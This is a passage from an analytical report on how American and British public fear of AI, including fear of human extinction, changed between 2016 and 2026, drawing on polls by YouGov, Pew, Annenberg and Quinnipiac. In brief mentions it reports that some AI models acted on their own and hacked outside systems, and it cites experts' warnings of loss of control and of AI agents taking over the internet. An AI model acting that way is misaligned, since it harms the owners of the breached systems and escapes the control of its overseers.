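Neither Hinton's interviews nor the statement caused a lasting rise in Americans' fear of extinction. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question again on 20 November, 43% were concerned, slightly fewer than in April. These polls are too far apart to show whether concern jumped in May and then faded.

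### A British question from before ChatGPT

YouGov's American figures begin after the open letter, so they can't show how much fear of extinction had already risen. Its British figures go back further, and come from asking people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction (YouGov 2023). In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI, and in February 2022, 7% did. About 15 months later, around the time of the extinction statement, 17% did. No other cause's share rose over those 15 months.

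GPT-3 came out between the first two of these surveys, which were more than five years apart, and the share of people choosing AI rose only two percentage points between them. This is about as close as the evidence gets to measuring GPT-3's effect on fear of extinction. The pandemic could have hidden a larger rise, because people who had just lived through COVID-19 may have used one of their three choices on disease. But 29% still chose pandemics in 2023, when the share choosing AI had more than doubled.

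AI had moved up Britons' list of possible catastrophes, though nuclear war was still far ahead at 55%. But the share who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed at around 10%. When YouGov asked what first came to mind about AI, 17% gave answers about the apocalypse and 52% about everyday effects, such as those on jobs.

The share of Britons who wanted the government to have realistic plans for dealing with threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Nearly half of the increase since 2016 came before ChatGPT's release.

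### As more people used it

If using chatbots made people afraid of AI, concern should have kept growing as more people used them. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that most surveys of opinion on AI cover only a single moment. Two organisations, however, have asked similar questions for long enough to check whether concern kept growing.

The figures on use below come from *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center study by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026). The figures on concern and excitement come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The last column gives the share who told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

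| Year | Used ChatGPT | More concerned than excited about AI | Concerned about extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | – |
| 2022 | – | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 46% in April, 43% in November |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 36% in November–December |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 37% in March, 43% in June |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September |

General concern rose sharply once and then stayed level for three years, while the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled. Pew changed its question about use in 2026, but that can't explain such a large increase. Fear of extinction fell ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, to 36% (YouGov, reported by MarketingProfs). By June 2025 it had risen again to 43% (YouGov 2025). The later polls had only about 1,100 respondents each, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

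Personal use also can't explain all of the 14-point rise in 2023. ChatGPT's users made up 18% of adults. If they had started with the same views as everyone else, 62% of them would not yet have been more concerned than excited. Even if all of that 62% had changed their minds, the national figure would have risen by only about 11 points (62% of 18). Many users liked ChatGPT, so their share of the rise must have been much smaller.

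Concern also rose at least as much among older people as among younger adults, even though older people probably used ChatGPT less. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 16 points among people aged 65 and over, and by 13 among adults under 30. In 2026, 28% of people aged 50 and over used ChatGPT, compared with 57% of younger adults, and there was probably a gap in 2023 too.

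Concern among young adults rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while concern among people 65 and over fell slightly. Long experience with chatbots may make people more worried, but pessimism about jobs and falling trust in businesses are another good explanation. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year.

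### Do users worry more than non-users?

Compared with non-users, frequent users were more worried about extinction in 2023 but expected less harm from AI in general by 2026. YouGov's 2023 poll compared people who never used AI tools with those who used them somewhat or very often. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. In that survey, non-users had not used AI in the past month, and heavy users had used it "many times" or almost every day.

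| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (April 2023) | 37% | – | 63% |
| AI will be bad for the United States (2026) | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for jobs (2026) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security (2026) | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (2026) | 64% | 60% | 60% |

The extinction figures are the best evidence that using AI makes people fear catastrophe, but age and knowledge of AI may partly explain them. Young people use AI more, and adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity. People who often used AI tools in April 2023 had probably also read a good deal about them, including the open letter. Those who knew more about AI also seemed more likely to fear extinction. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they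 knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of everyone.

The Annenberg figures have the opposite problem, because people who dislike AI have good reason to avoid it. Between Annenberg's surveys in early spring and summer 2026, which mostly reached the same people, the share of adults who didn't use AI rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of non-users who expected AI to harm the country rose from 46% to 54%. Some people may have come to dislike AI and then stopped using it.

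Heavy users saw more benefits from AI, and 72% of them expected it to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. But they were just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. A chatbot that writes a decent report in ten seconds is useful to an office worker and may also make the worker worry about losing their job.

None of these surveys followed the same people before and after they first used a chatbot. An experiment that gave a chatbot to randomly selected non-users could measure its effect on fear much better.

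### News coverage and warnings

Most of the rise in concern in 2023 must therefore have had other causes, and the obvious candidates are news coverage and the warnings it carried. Coverage started to grow in January and February, before the open letter. But Pew's surveys fell at either end of this period, so they can't show whether concern rose with the first wave of stories or only after the experts spoke up.

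Press coverage and the warnings were also not really separate. Nearly everyone who heard Hinton's warning heard it through the press, and editors probably gave him more space because readers already knew about ChatGPT. The warnings also depended on improvements in the technology. Hinton changed his mind as he watched AI systems get better, so a free chatbot in 2020 could have given him an audience without the same reason to be alarmed.

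Events in September 2026 somewhat support the idea that warnings matter. Leading AI scientists backed an Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Days later Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

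Within three weeks, several polls reported widespread fear. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. These polls used different questions from earlier ones, so they can't show how much of the fear was new. They also followed more than the warnings. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had acted on their own, and some of Anthropic's had hacked into outside systems.

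Personal use of AI is a poor explanation for why concern grew among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about extinction in 2023. By September 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Yet only 18% of very liberal Americans regularly used AI in March 2026, compared with 28% of very conservative ones (YouGov, 2026). More likely, people were taking cues from politicians and news outlets they trusted. Democratic senators such as Chris Van Hollen were calling for mandatory safeguards, and liberals may also have become more suspicious of large technology companies.

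Trust in the people running AI companies probably does not explain why the warnings worked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them. A distrusted executive might still be persuasive when warning about the company's own product, since this seems to go against the company's interests. Independent scientists such as Hinton may also have been more convincing than executives. The surveys do not distinguish between these two explanations.

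### What people fear in 2026

More than a billion people now use ChatGPT every week, and Americans' worries about AI range from higher electricity bills to human extinction. The surveys below used different questions and samples, so the table is not a ranking. A poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument supplied the figure for how many people think extinction is likely. Jain (2026) describes the poll in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

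| Worry | Share of Americans | Survey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make their personal information less secure | 71% | Gottfried and colleagues, February |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 71% | Pew Research Center, June |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | 61% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 61% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
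| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Think it likely that AI will cause human extinction | 27% of voters | Jain, May–June |

The gap between 73% and 27% comes partly from the wording. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, which a cautious person can easily say yes to. The Argument asked what was likely, and did so before the September warnings. An earlier YouGov poll for Yahoo suggests that such answers may not be settled beliefs. Android Central (2025) covered it under a headline saying most Americans thought AI would one day destroy humanity, but 61% of the same respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two answers could be consistent if respondents meant that people would use AI to destroy humanity, but many had probably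 not thought the question through.

When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Misuse was also the main danger journalists wrote about in 2020. But fear of losing control of AI is now common, and it has begun to affect what people want from companies. Over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

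Jobs remain the more immediate worry for many people. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Only 30% of workers were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

Fear of extinction has had less effect on how people rank political issues. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Some may feel that they can do nothing about extinction, or expect it to happen far in the future. Data centres are much easier to oppose. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to building them nearby rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country did not change significantly.
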